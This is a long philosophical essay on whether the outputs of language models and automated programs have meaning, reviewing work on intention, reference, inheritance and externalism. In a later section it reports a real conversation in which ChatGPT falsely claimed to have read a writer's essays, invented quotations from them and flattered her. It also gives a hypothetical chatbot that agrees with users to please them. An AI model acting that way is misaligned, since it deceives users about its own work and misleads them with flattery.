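Unread exchanges can also have social effects. Esposito reported in 2017 that automatic programs carried out more than 70 per cent of Wall Street trading. Luhmann counted payments as communications, and one automated payment can lead to another without anybody looking at either. His followers must therefore either deny that such payments are communications or accept that some communications need no mind to attend to them. Either way, one firm owes another money, because people have set up a market in which automated orders are binding.

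Banks and de Graaf (2020), in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, could readily include the two programs because they assign the roles of sender and receiver by function. They hold that machine-made meaning may be "different from but not lesser than" human-made meaning. They define a system as making meaning when it responds to a signal from its surroundings, extracting information and assigning value. A thermostat that registers a cold room and switches on the heating arguably does this too, so their definition is too broad to explain what makes the reply about the contract false.

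Suppose the designers let the two programs shorten their messages, and after some weeks the employer's software sends "k7" where it used to send "contract ended". Nobody chose this code or knows about it. The code is a better candidate than the chatbot for meaning made in an interaction without human participants.

But what would make a use of "k7" wrong? If the employer's software sends it about somebody who still works there, the designers can call that an error, because they wanted accurate reports and an applicant may lose a flat. A follower of Ruth Millikan might say that the code's history sets the standard, since "k7" survived by getting the right files closed. But which files were the right ones depends on what the designers wanted. Without their purposes and anyone who could be harmed, the circumstances in which the software sent "k7" would merely have changed. Luhmann's theory could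 describe the messages continuing either way, whereas the concept of precariousness lets us identify what is missing, which is anyone for whom the change would be a failure.

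## Can a language model's words inherit their meaning from human speakers?

When the employer's software sends "Contract ended 31 March", it uses words that English speakers gave a meaning long before anyone wrote the software. Language models do the same on a much larger scale, since most of the text they learn from was written by people. The simplest account of machine-written text is therefore that its words inherit their meaning from the people who used them before. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they inherit nothing of the kind. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

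1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those intentions and attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a letter that a model drafted and nobody read lacks literal content as well as speaker meaning. The sentence "Your application is complete" in such a letter would therefore be neither true nor false.

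### Sita and the bat

The case for the first premise begins with a speaker, Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, so the sentence can express either of two propositions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that Sita's intention determines which one she has expressed.

In the most persuasive version, Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally assume she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention counts for more than the only interpretation her hearers could reasonably have chosen.

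In another version, Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The first speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported, and she may not know what she has reported.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. Readers who know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses will assume that Sita was wearing them. Maya could also have been wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita could have been wearing Maya's, and the words alone don't determine which of these four readings is correct. "Tall" also depends on context, because it needs a standard of comparison. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. If she says "Malik is quite tall", her sentence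 is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-old boys, who average between 102 and 109 centimetres, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

These examples show that something has to determine which reading is correct, and when a person is speaking, their intention is a good candidate. They don't show that a sentence means nothing when its reading is left undetermined. If a program produced the sentence about the glasses and it was true, one could still conclude that Sita or Maya was wearing red glasses, which would be hard to explain if the sentence meant nothing.

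### From some words to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in four steps that every expression needs an intention to select its meaning. This would include the many words that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context, which a model might otherwise be able to use meaningfully.

First, marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves. As David Lewis pointed out, there are infinitely many possible languages, and the same string could mean something different in each. Second, conventions give a string its meaning in a community, but they are arbitrary and vary with time and place. "Awful" and "bully", for example, have changed their meanings. Third, people can communicate only if they interpret a string the same way. Fourth, a speaker must therefore intend to use one particular set of conventions. If Sita says, "There is something in the boot", she may mean the back of a car, as British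 speakers do, or footwear, as Canadians do. Her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think speakers can mean whatever they like. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita can't use "boot" to talk about the back of a car, because she has no reason to think her audience would recognise the intention. She doesn't have to think consciously about conventions, because her attitudes can be implicit and show in her behaviour even if she couldn't put them into words. Roughly, Sita has a separate concept for each meaning of "bat", and she intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak.

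The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. If a string could belong to infinitely many languages, something must connect it with one of them, but this need not be an intention that its producer has at the time. A machine that stamps metal discs makes pound coins in the Royal Mint and tokens in a fairground workshop, and it intends nothing in either place. Similarly, a printed word might belong to English because of where the printer's text came from. The Toronto example even supports this, since Sita's surroundings limit what she can say with the word, whatever she would like to intend.

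### What the model lacks

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. Software divides a language model's text into tokens based on how often strings of letters occur, so a token may be a meaningless string such as "ee" or "ea". The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and "bat" has the same vector whether people were writing about the animal or the sports equipment. Engineers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers identifies them as language.

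The model also chooses its words differently from a person. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and wants to pass this on. She can word it in many ways, but they all express what she believes. A model picks each token partly at random from a list of likely ones. These tokens need not all fit the same message, so the model may give inconsistent answers if asked the same question again.

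The point about vectors is true only of the first stage of processing. Grindrod explains that in older systems such as Word2vec, from 2013, "bank" had one vector for both rivers and money. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each word starts with a fixed vector, which successive layers adjust to reflect the surrounding words. Millière and Buckner give the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where this process can connect "it" with "class". By the later layers, "bat" will therefore have different vectors in a passage about caves and one about cricket. Researchers can also test whether a model uses what its vectors encode. When they erased information about whether a subject was singular or plural, the model became worse at choosing the right verb form.

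So a model can distinguish the two meanings of "bat", and the difference can affect what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require Sita to have an internal state that corresponds to one meaning of the word and explains what she says. The model comes closer to meeting this requirement than they allow. But they can still object that the model's state reflects only which words tend to appear near "bat", and isn't about animals.

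### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) made an earlier and more famous version of that objection in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match expressions with the communicative intentions they can evoke. Understanding an expression e means working out the intention i behind it. A system that learns only from text is given many expressions but no intentions, or anything else outside language, so they conclude that it can't learn which intentions go with which expressions.

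They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say this in response to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give any useful advice. Bender and Koller say that its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A attributed meaning to them.

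They also gave A's plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models have improved a lot since then. A current chatbot will give someone in A's position sensible advice about bears, because people have written plenty of it. Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science and computer programming. So text contains much more usable information about the world than the octopus story suggests.

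Many models now learn from images and human feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other evidence of what people are talking about, so their argument doesn't cover such models. Some philosophers think that human feedback in particular gives a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Grindrod finds it odd that this relatively small final stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when models could already write impressively without it.

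However, better answers don't settle whether the octopus's words had any meaning. Bender and Koller were mainly asking what a system can learn. Even if the octopus never learned what a coconut is, its word "coconut" might still have referred to coconuts, because it got the word from two people who handled them every day.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, build on this idea by imagining ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it.

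As in Kripke's examples, Luke refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. His knowledge of Peano doesn't explain this, since he has only read one short, mistaken sentence about him. A language model may have got the name from the same sentence. Its training text is therefore more than bare strings, because the strings have histories that connect them with things, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

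Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. They end with an imagined case. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would say that his words refer to things outside. The case is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reference requires the senses, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that reference requires intentions, because Izzy has a mind and presumably wants to get out.

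Grindrod defends inheritance in two other ways. The first treats models as consumers in what Evans calls naming practices, because they have stored the information that people associate with names. For instance, they can classify the three names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as a person, a place and an organisation. Unlike people, they cannot also be producers, who deal with the named things themselves.

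Grindrod's second defence uses Ruth Millikan's theory that words survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. A statement's function is to give the hearer a true belief. It keeps this function even when it fails to perform it, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping. On this theory, each use of a word gets its function from the earlier uses it reproduces, whatever is in the speaker's mind. Earlier uses of "Peano" help to explain why a model writes the name, but they have nothing to do with the ants' tracks.

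Grindrod wants to deny that very simple programs, which choose each word only by looking at the one before, produce meaningful text. He thinks that large models, unlike these, pick up the reasons why people use a word where they do. The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)* objects that a model's success doesn't show that it has picked up meanings, and that anyone who finds meaning in a large model's text must also find it in a simple program's. The first objection is fair if success is the only evidence, but experiments that alter a model's internal states provide another kind. The second is less of a problem than it sounds, because part of it can be accepted.

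Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and it does so in every copy of the book. It would still refer to him if a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning *basic* and the copy's *derivative*.

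Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald consider a series of programs. One picks words at random from a collection of texts. Each word is a copy and means what the original meant, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it does so by fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald don't count the result as a sentence. Another program takes an existing sentence and swaps the names, which might give "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false and nobody has ever written it, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure that holds the words together.

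Grammatical structure isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a language model's sentences have derivative meaning because the model preserves *intelligibility*. It reliably produces intelligible text when it has learned from intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. Their proposal explains how the simplest programs can copy meaningful words without writing meaningful sentences.

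### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Kripke held that people who borrow a name must intend to keep its reference. He wouldn't meet this condition if he called an aardvark Napoleon. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the condition to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen. In their version of the Peano story, Lucy reads the mistaken sentence on a web page and repeats it to her teacher. They agree that she refers to Peano, but not just because she came across his name. On their account, she acquired a concept of Peano from the page, and this concept explains her use of the name. If she later called her own aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept. They argue that a model has no such concepts and so can't defer to anyone.

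Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this kind of objection. They reject the demand that speakers intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because by that standard Luke would be talking about Gödel. They find it more plausible that speakers must implicitly intend to follow their community's use of the word. They leave open whether models can do this, but warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community.

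Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build models to reproduce the patterns in human text, which ensures that the models keep using a name as people have used it. Pepp drops the requirement of an intention altogether, arguing that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and that mechanical repetition is enough.

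Koch's answer is better because it preserves the distinction Kripke used intention to draw, between continuing an old use of a name and starting a new one. If mechanical repetition were enough, it would be harder to explain why "Napoleon", used as an aardvark's name, doesn't refer to the emperor. A model's text can reflect this distinction without an intention. What the model writes next will fit the emperor if it is writing about Napoleon at Waterloo, and the aardvark if it is continuing a story about an aardvark of that name.

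### Which bat?

Deference explains where a word's meaning comes from, but when a word has several meanings, it doesn't settle which one a particular use has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this point with the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. Cappelen and Dever suggested that a name used by an AI system refers to the main source of the information the system associates with that name. On this view, if the main source is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

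This is a good objection to any theory that fixes a name's reference once, from everything the model has read. It is much weaker if each use of a name can continue some earlier uses and not others. The chatbot writes "Muhammad" in this message because the name is in the customer's file, and whoever created the file used the name for this customer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept something similar. They say that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate "assuming that it is not piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". But almost everything a chatbot writes answers a prompt. If a father types that his son is five and 130 centimetres tall, and asks whether this is unusual, the reply "He is quite tall" gets its standard of comparison from the question. They also accept that when Sita reports what she overheard about the bat, someone else's intention determines which kind of bat she is talking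 about. It is hard to see why someone else's intention couldn't also determine what a model's words mean.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. On their view, someone who took it to mean sports equipment would be unwise, but wouldn't strictly be misunderstanding anything. This is very hard to believe. A pupil who concluded from this answer that cricket bats can fly would have misread it, because the question was about mammals.

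Some sentences do remain ambiguous. If a model begins a story with the two sentences about Sita and Maya, nothing before them determines who was wearing the glasses. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can fix what an earlier word referred to. If the story continues, "Without them she would never have recognised her friend", Sita was wearing them. If it never returns to the subject, there may be no answer, whereas a human author could have had one of the women in mind. A model can't inherit that intention, though Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that ordinary linguistic conventions make chatbots' text meaningful without such intentions.

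### Names that nobody has used before

A word can't inherit a reference it has never had. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose a historical person, invent a name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight. In a harder task they describe, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and then uses the names to describe it. They expected models to manage this, and by 2026 Millière and Buckner were describing it as something models appear able to do.

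Could the new names get their reference from some human intention? Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources:

- *The people who gave feedback during training.* But models without this training could probably do the task too.
- *The model's creators.* A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text.
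- *The person who wrote the prompt.* But the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising, but doubt that it can distinguish a model's text from marks that the wind has made in the sand, since a reader could understand both equally well.

The third reply is weaker than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald themselves hold that words a program picks at random don't form a sentence, even when they look like one. By that standard, the model hasn't been asked for a new name, and it is much less obvious what its answer refers to.

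Inheritance also explains the picture task more easily than they suggest, even though both the name and the object are new. If a model writes "I'll call the circle on the left Zib", every word except the last is old, and so is the practice of introducing a name this way. Mathematicians do it when they write "Let n be the number of students". The old words pick out the circle, and the sentence gives it the new name.

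The name "Marion Starlight" is a harder case, because the model had to keep the person's identity secret. The clues also don't single out Robespierre. Saint-Just sat on the Committee of Public Safety too and died with him, and Sieyès, who outlived them both by decades, wrote the most famous pamphlet about the third estate. If the name still refers to Robespierre, something other than the clues must connect it with him.

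Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model's own intention could make "Marion Starlight" stand for Robespierre. They appeal to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Nobody needs to credit a falling apple with a desire to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply and predicts more. But supposing that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre is a simple way to predict how it will answer further questions about Marion. They conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

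If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. But interpretationism is disputed, and one secretive answer is weak evidence. The prediction could at least be tested with further questions. If the model answers that Marion Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer, it is using the name for Robespierre, but if its answers switch between the three men, the name never referred to any of them.

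### Learning from text that means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that chatbots' answers can seem to mean something, even if they are meaningless, because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them. They imagine that Sita comes across an ant's trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". She may read it automatically, although she would agree on reflection that the ant has not told her anything. In reading it, she pretends that a competent speaker of English produced it. They call the meaning that readers attribute in both cases *ersatz* meaning.

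This pretence can be useful. Someone who asks about flying mammals will interpret "bat" in the way most likely to teach them something, and so may gain a true belief or even knowledge. They aren't learning from testimony, because on this view the chatbot hasn't asserted anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open exactly how the knowledge arises.

They think that Lederman and Mahowald have also found only ersatz meaning. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Rachel Carson wrote, whereas a model writes something new. Lederman and Mahowald say that the new text is intelligible. If a reader can understand it without converging with the model on an interpretation, then intelligibility is trivial, because any string makes sense in some possible language. If understanding does require convergence, then nobody can understand the text, because the model has no interpretation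 for the reader to converge on.

A third possibility is that readers converge with the people whose usage the model learned. The relevant language is then English, rather than just any language in which the string would make sense.

In another argument against Lederman and Mahowald, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same strings as a model trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility.

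But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page in either language, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. An externalist would expect the two models' words to differ in meaning because the models have different histories, just as Oscar's "water" differs in meaning from Twin Oscar's.

The two communities also help to show what is wrong with explaining our knowledge by pretence. People who read a chatbot's answers as English form true beliefs far more often than they would by chance. They could pretend just as well that the answers were in the other community's language, but they would not then have the same success. Any explanation of this difference has to mention that the people who wrote the training text used "bat" and "mammal" to talk about real animals, that they were often right, and that the model's answers depend on what they wrote. Defenders of inheritance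 say that this same connection gives the model's words their meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the connection makes the text a useful sign, as smoke is of fire, but doesn't make it language. Lederman and Mahowald considered this idea but couldn't work out what the text would be a sign of. The idea also has trouble explaining how the housing office's letter can be false, since natural signs such as Grice's spots can't be. An applicant who loses her place in the queue because of the letter has reason to call it false, and she isn't complaining about her own pretence.

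## Do machines call for a new theory of meaning?

An applicant who calls the housing office's letter false takes it for granted that the letter means something. Stone and Stojnić point out that three claims about such text can't all be true, although each has something in its favour:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whatever produces them has communicative intentions.
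3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful. People who think it is meaningful disagree about what to give up instead. Cappelen and Dever want to rebuild the theory of meaning so that it no longer fits only humans, and they now also credit chatbots with intentions. Stone and Stojnić think meaning never required such intentions, even in people, so a correct theory of human language already covers chatbots. Leighton thinks we can learn most of what we need to know about machines without choosing a theory.

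### A credit score of 550

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever imagine Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. The bank can tell Lucie that the number means she is a poor credit risk, but she also wants to know *why* it means that. Nobody at the bank worked out the number, and SmartCredit is unlikely to have the intentions that Grice described.

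Cappelen and Dever take an externalist theory built for humans, remove the features that only humans have, and apply what is left to machines. They call the result "de-anthropocentrized" externalism. Kripke's account of names, for example, relies on baptisms and speakers' intentions, but a credit program is not involved in baptisms and may have no intentions. In the theory's general form, contact with samples ties an expression to something in the world, and later uses depend on this tie.

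Training ties SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk. People label the files of past borrowers as high risk or low risk. The program takes a file and produces a probability that the borrower is high risk. An algorithm measures how far this probability is from the human label and adjusts the program to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program can assess a file that nobody has labelled, such as Lucie's. Its output means that she is high risk because of the tie made in training.

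Coders will mark some people wrongly. If the output meant only "similar to the people we marked", the program would be right whenever it repeated a coder's mistake. But a few wrong marks needn't change what the output means, any more than pointing to a glass of gin and calling it "water", as in Putnam's example, changes what "water" means.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss different ways to measure the errors. Let y be 1 if the coders marked a borrower as high risk and 0 if they didn't. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log-loss is −ln p when y is 1, and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. If the program gives a high-risk borrower a p of 0.1, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log-loss is about 2.3. If it gives 0.01, the Brier score rises only to 0.98, while the log-loss doubles to about 4.6, so log-loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Two banks that use the same files but different measures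 may therefore get programs that disagree about Lucie. It would be odd to conclude that the programs mean different things by "high risk", because then they wouldn't be disagreeing. An externalist can say that the samples fix which property the output is about, while the measure affects how well the program detects it.

But the samples can't do this on their own. On one rival interpretation, the output means that a borrower speculates in bitcoin. Suppose that all the borrowers marked as high risk did so and none of the others did. A program could then match every mark just by detecting bitcoin trades.

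One of Cappelen and Dever's own principles seems to favour the wrong interpretation here. A theory designed for humans tells us to choose the interpretation on which speakers know the most. Because SmartCredit may not know anything, Cappelen and Dever apply this principle to the people who use its output. But if the program detects bitcoin trades perfectly and risk only roughly, the bank would learn more by treating its output as a report about bitcoin. Suppose Lucie trades in bitcoin but has never missed a payment. On the bitcoin interpretation the program is right about her, although she has every reason to say that it is wrong. It is wrong because the coders sorted people by risk, which is what the bank wanted to know about. So people still help to fix the content, but they do it by sorting the examples and deciding what the program is for rather than by producing the message.

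### The pet rock

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, look for an "abstractive sweet spot", where a human theory of meaning is made general enough to cover machines but not so general that everything counts as meaningful. They test the idea on a pet rock. Alex claims that the rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, follows no conventions and belongs to no chain of speakers. Alex replies that these are only the human ways of meaning something, and that rocks do it through the position of their quartz crystals.

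Cappelen and Dever answer by comparing content with recessions. Creatures without banks or jobs could still have a recession, for instance if their bartering declined. But they couldn't have one just because they all needed haircuts, since a recession is a slowdown in economic growth and needing a haircut couldn't amount to that. Similarly, if having content means having truth conditions, then whatever gives a thing its content must explain how it comes to have truth conditions, which the position of some crystals can't do.

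This constraint rules out Alex's rock, but it only works if we already know what sort of content to look for. For stranger systems, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what content is *for*. They imagine a program that helps to run the global economy and whose outputs stand for probability distributions over strategies in games. We can count these distributions as contents if attributing them helps us to assess how well the program guides the economy.

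But people gave the program that job, so human purposes again provide the standard. Cappelen and Dever accept that even this approach might fail for a sufficiently odd system. They would then look for common ground at a still more general level, and they see no limit in principle to how far this could go. At some point, though, generalizing further stops helping. If nobody can say what would count as a mistake by the system, we have no better reason than Alex had to think it means anything.

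### Contents we have no words for

If machines don't get their contents the way people do, they may have contents that people lack. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, traffic data and much else into a program, which picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. These may share a factor that no human language can name, or even describe at length. A map-making program that was free to improve its own methods could end up making things that nobody recognised as maps.

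Such contents would be impossible to translate, but Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to cope with them. In *bridging*, we find a content of our own that does a similar job. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but someone who treats one as the other will still understand most of what is going on. In *integration*, we adopt the machine's category and give it a name, such as "gloobish".

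"Gloobish" could mean "has the feature that the program picks out when its red light flashes", or it could stand for the feature itself, in which case the program only determines which feature that is. Putnam distinguished two readings of "this is water" in much the same way. If the engineers had connected the light to something else, "gloobish" would have applied to different things on the first reading but not on the second. Only the second reading would give people a new concept. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people could acquire this concept by deferring to a machine, because deferring to someone may involve believing that they know more about the subject.

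Alien content is quite plausible for a program that sorts things. We could test for it by checking whether lifespans also fall in other places where the program detects the factor. Alien content is much less plausible for a chatbot that writes English, but Cappelen and Dever warn that English words don't guarantee English content. They suggest that when GPT-3 produces "snow is white", the meaning might depend on how the archive that supplied much of its training text collects web pages.

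Nothing rules this out, but another of their points counts against it. They argue that the way words get their meaning depends on how people behave. Kripke's theory is true of our names partly because we care about who is at the start of the chain, and we could have behaved differently. People already treat a chatbot's text as English. They look up the names in it, follow its directions and complain when the directions are wrong. If a community's behaviour determines how its words get their meaning, this behaviour favours the ordinary English meanings.

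### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when somebody asks it for the capital of France. They then add assumptions about how mental abilities depend on one another, roughly that answering a question requires understanding it and that understanding it requires having beliefs. From these they conclude that ChatGPT has a whole network of mental states.

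Much of the book's defence replies to bad objections. Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" is the redescription fallacy again, and the book compares it to calling a van Gogh just pigment in oil. It also denies that a chatbot's mistakes show that it has no mind. Humans can't say what happened 742 days ago, for example, but aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude from this that we are mindless.

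Both replies are good, but they only remove reasons for denying that chatbots have minds. The positive case rests on the observations, and a sceptic can say that ChatGPT "understands" a question only in the sense that a search "finds" a page. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who talk this way about ChatGPT are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. They may be right, but those people could still be mistaken about ChatGPT.

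Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what we know about how it works. Training on people's rankings gives a chatbot a preference for certain text, but that preference needn't be an intention to convey anything. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right, and adds that she thinks it's P. A program that has learned that people like the word "yes" might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. This doesn't prove that chatbots lack intentions, since people also choose words to please. But it would be useful to have an account of chatbots' text that doesn't depend on whether they have intentions.

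### The essays that ChatGPT hadn't read

Stone and Stojnić build their own account around a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published as screenshots in June 2025. Guinzburg had asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays to send to a literary agent. It offered to pick the strongest, and when she asked how it would know, it replied that it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link to one essay, and it praised her "stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Later she asked whether it was really reading the essays, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Eventually it admitted that it couldn't open some of the essays, but falsely implied that it had read others.

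Anybody appalled by this conversation thinks that ChatGPT's statements about reading the essays were false. But meaningless marks can't be false, flatter anyone, misquote an essay or contradict what came before. So critics of chatbots have to assume that the text has meaning, just as admirers do.

Stone and Stojnić therefore call meaning "a low bar". Text can be meaningful without being good and without a mind behind it. Even true text isn't necessarily good. Suppose a later chatbot really could judge prose and found Guinzburg's essays stunning. Stone and Stojnić think its gushing praise would still be manipulative, because it would encourage her to rely on the chatbot and keep using it. They make the same complaint about ChatGPT's unsolicited offer to write her letter to the agent.

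A sceptic can instead say that ChatGPT produced text that readers tend to *take* as a claim to have read the essays. Stone and Stojnić object that this description of the conversation is cumbersome, which hardly refutes it. Their better objection is that the same reasoning would make the meaning of human speech an illusion, because people's words often don't match their intentions, though the strength of this objection depends on the examples.

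In one of them, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor is thinking of Mary, who has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane, and can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. Here an intentionalist can reply with good reason that the doctor also intended to talk about the patient in Room 9, and that the nurse acted on that intention.

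Slips of the tongue are harder to explain this way. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but she says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because her answer is false, even though she never intended to say anything about rats.

### How "rats" came out

Psychologists who study speech production attribute such slips to how words are selected. A speaker's thought activates an entry in a kind of mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to entries for related words. The most active entry is selected, and later stages supply its grammar and sounds. Usually this entry fits the thought, but sometimes the entry for a related word is more active.

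Stone and Stojnić hold that the winning entry determines which word the speaker has used, whatever she intended. "Racket", for example, is two words. The word for sports equipment comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. A speaker has used the sports word if the entry that produced it belongs to the history that goes back to Arabic. The word then has its ordinary meaning, whether or not she intends it.

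Their account also handles Sita's mistake about the cricket bat. The entry for the animal produced her word, so she said something false about an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the same verdict by appealing to her intention, but that approach gives the wrong result for the quiz contestant. Their account handles Kripke's aardvark too, because its name is a new word that happens to be spelled like the emperor's.

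Language models don't have a mental dictionary like a human's, but Stone and Stojnić argue that vectors adjusted to the context do the same job, so that a model writing about tennis selects the sports word. They compare such a model with a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

This account is persuasive, but it relies on more than convention. Convention settles what each of the two words means, while which word someone has used depends on what happened inside them. Stone and Stojnić have replaced the speaker's intention with a process the speaker doesn't control. Whoever or whatever produces the words therefore still matters, and evidence about a chatbot has to come from studying how it works.

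### Whom did Liz poke?

Stone and Stojnić argue that the rules of language determine who a pronoun refers to, whereas many philosophers think it refers to whoever the speaker has in mind. On their account, the rules rank the people in a conversation by prominence as it goes on, and "she" refers to the highest-ranked female.

The ranking depends partly on how sentences are connected. If someone says that John took a train from Paris to Istanbul and adds that he has family there, we understand this as the reason for his trip. If she adds instead that he likes spinach, we wonder how that is related to the trip. Looking for a connection also affects how we read "him" in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." We take "him" to be Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, but Stanley if the speaker is comparing what Phil and Liz each did to somebody.

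An intentionalist could say that we are just guessing what the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić counter with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence, and it would make good sense for "her" to mean Thatcher. Yet people feel that the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If hearers simply looked for the most likely intention, they would settle on Thatcher. This suggests a rule that a pronoun in such a comparison refers to whoever has the same grammatical position in the first half as the pronoun has in the second.

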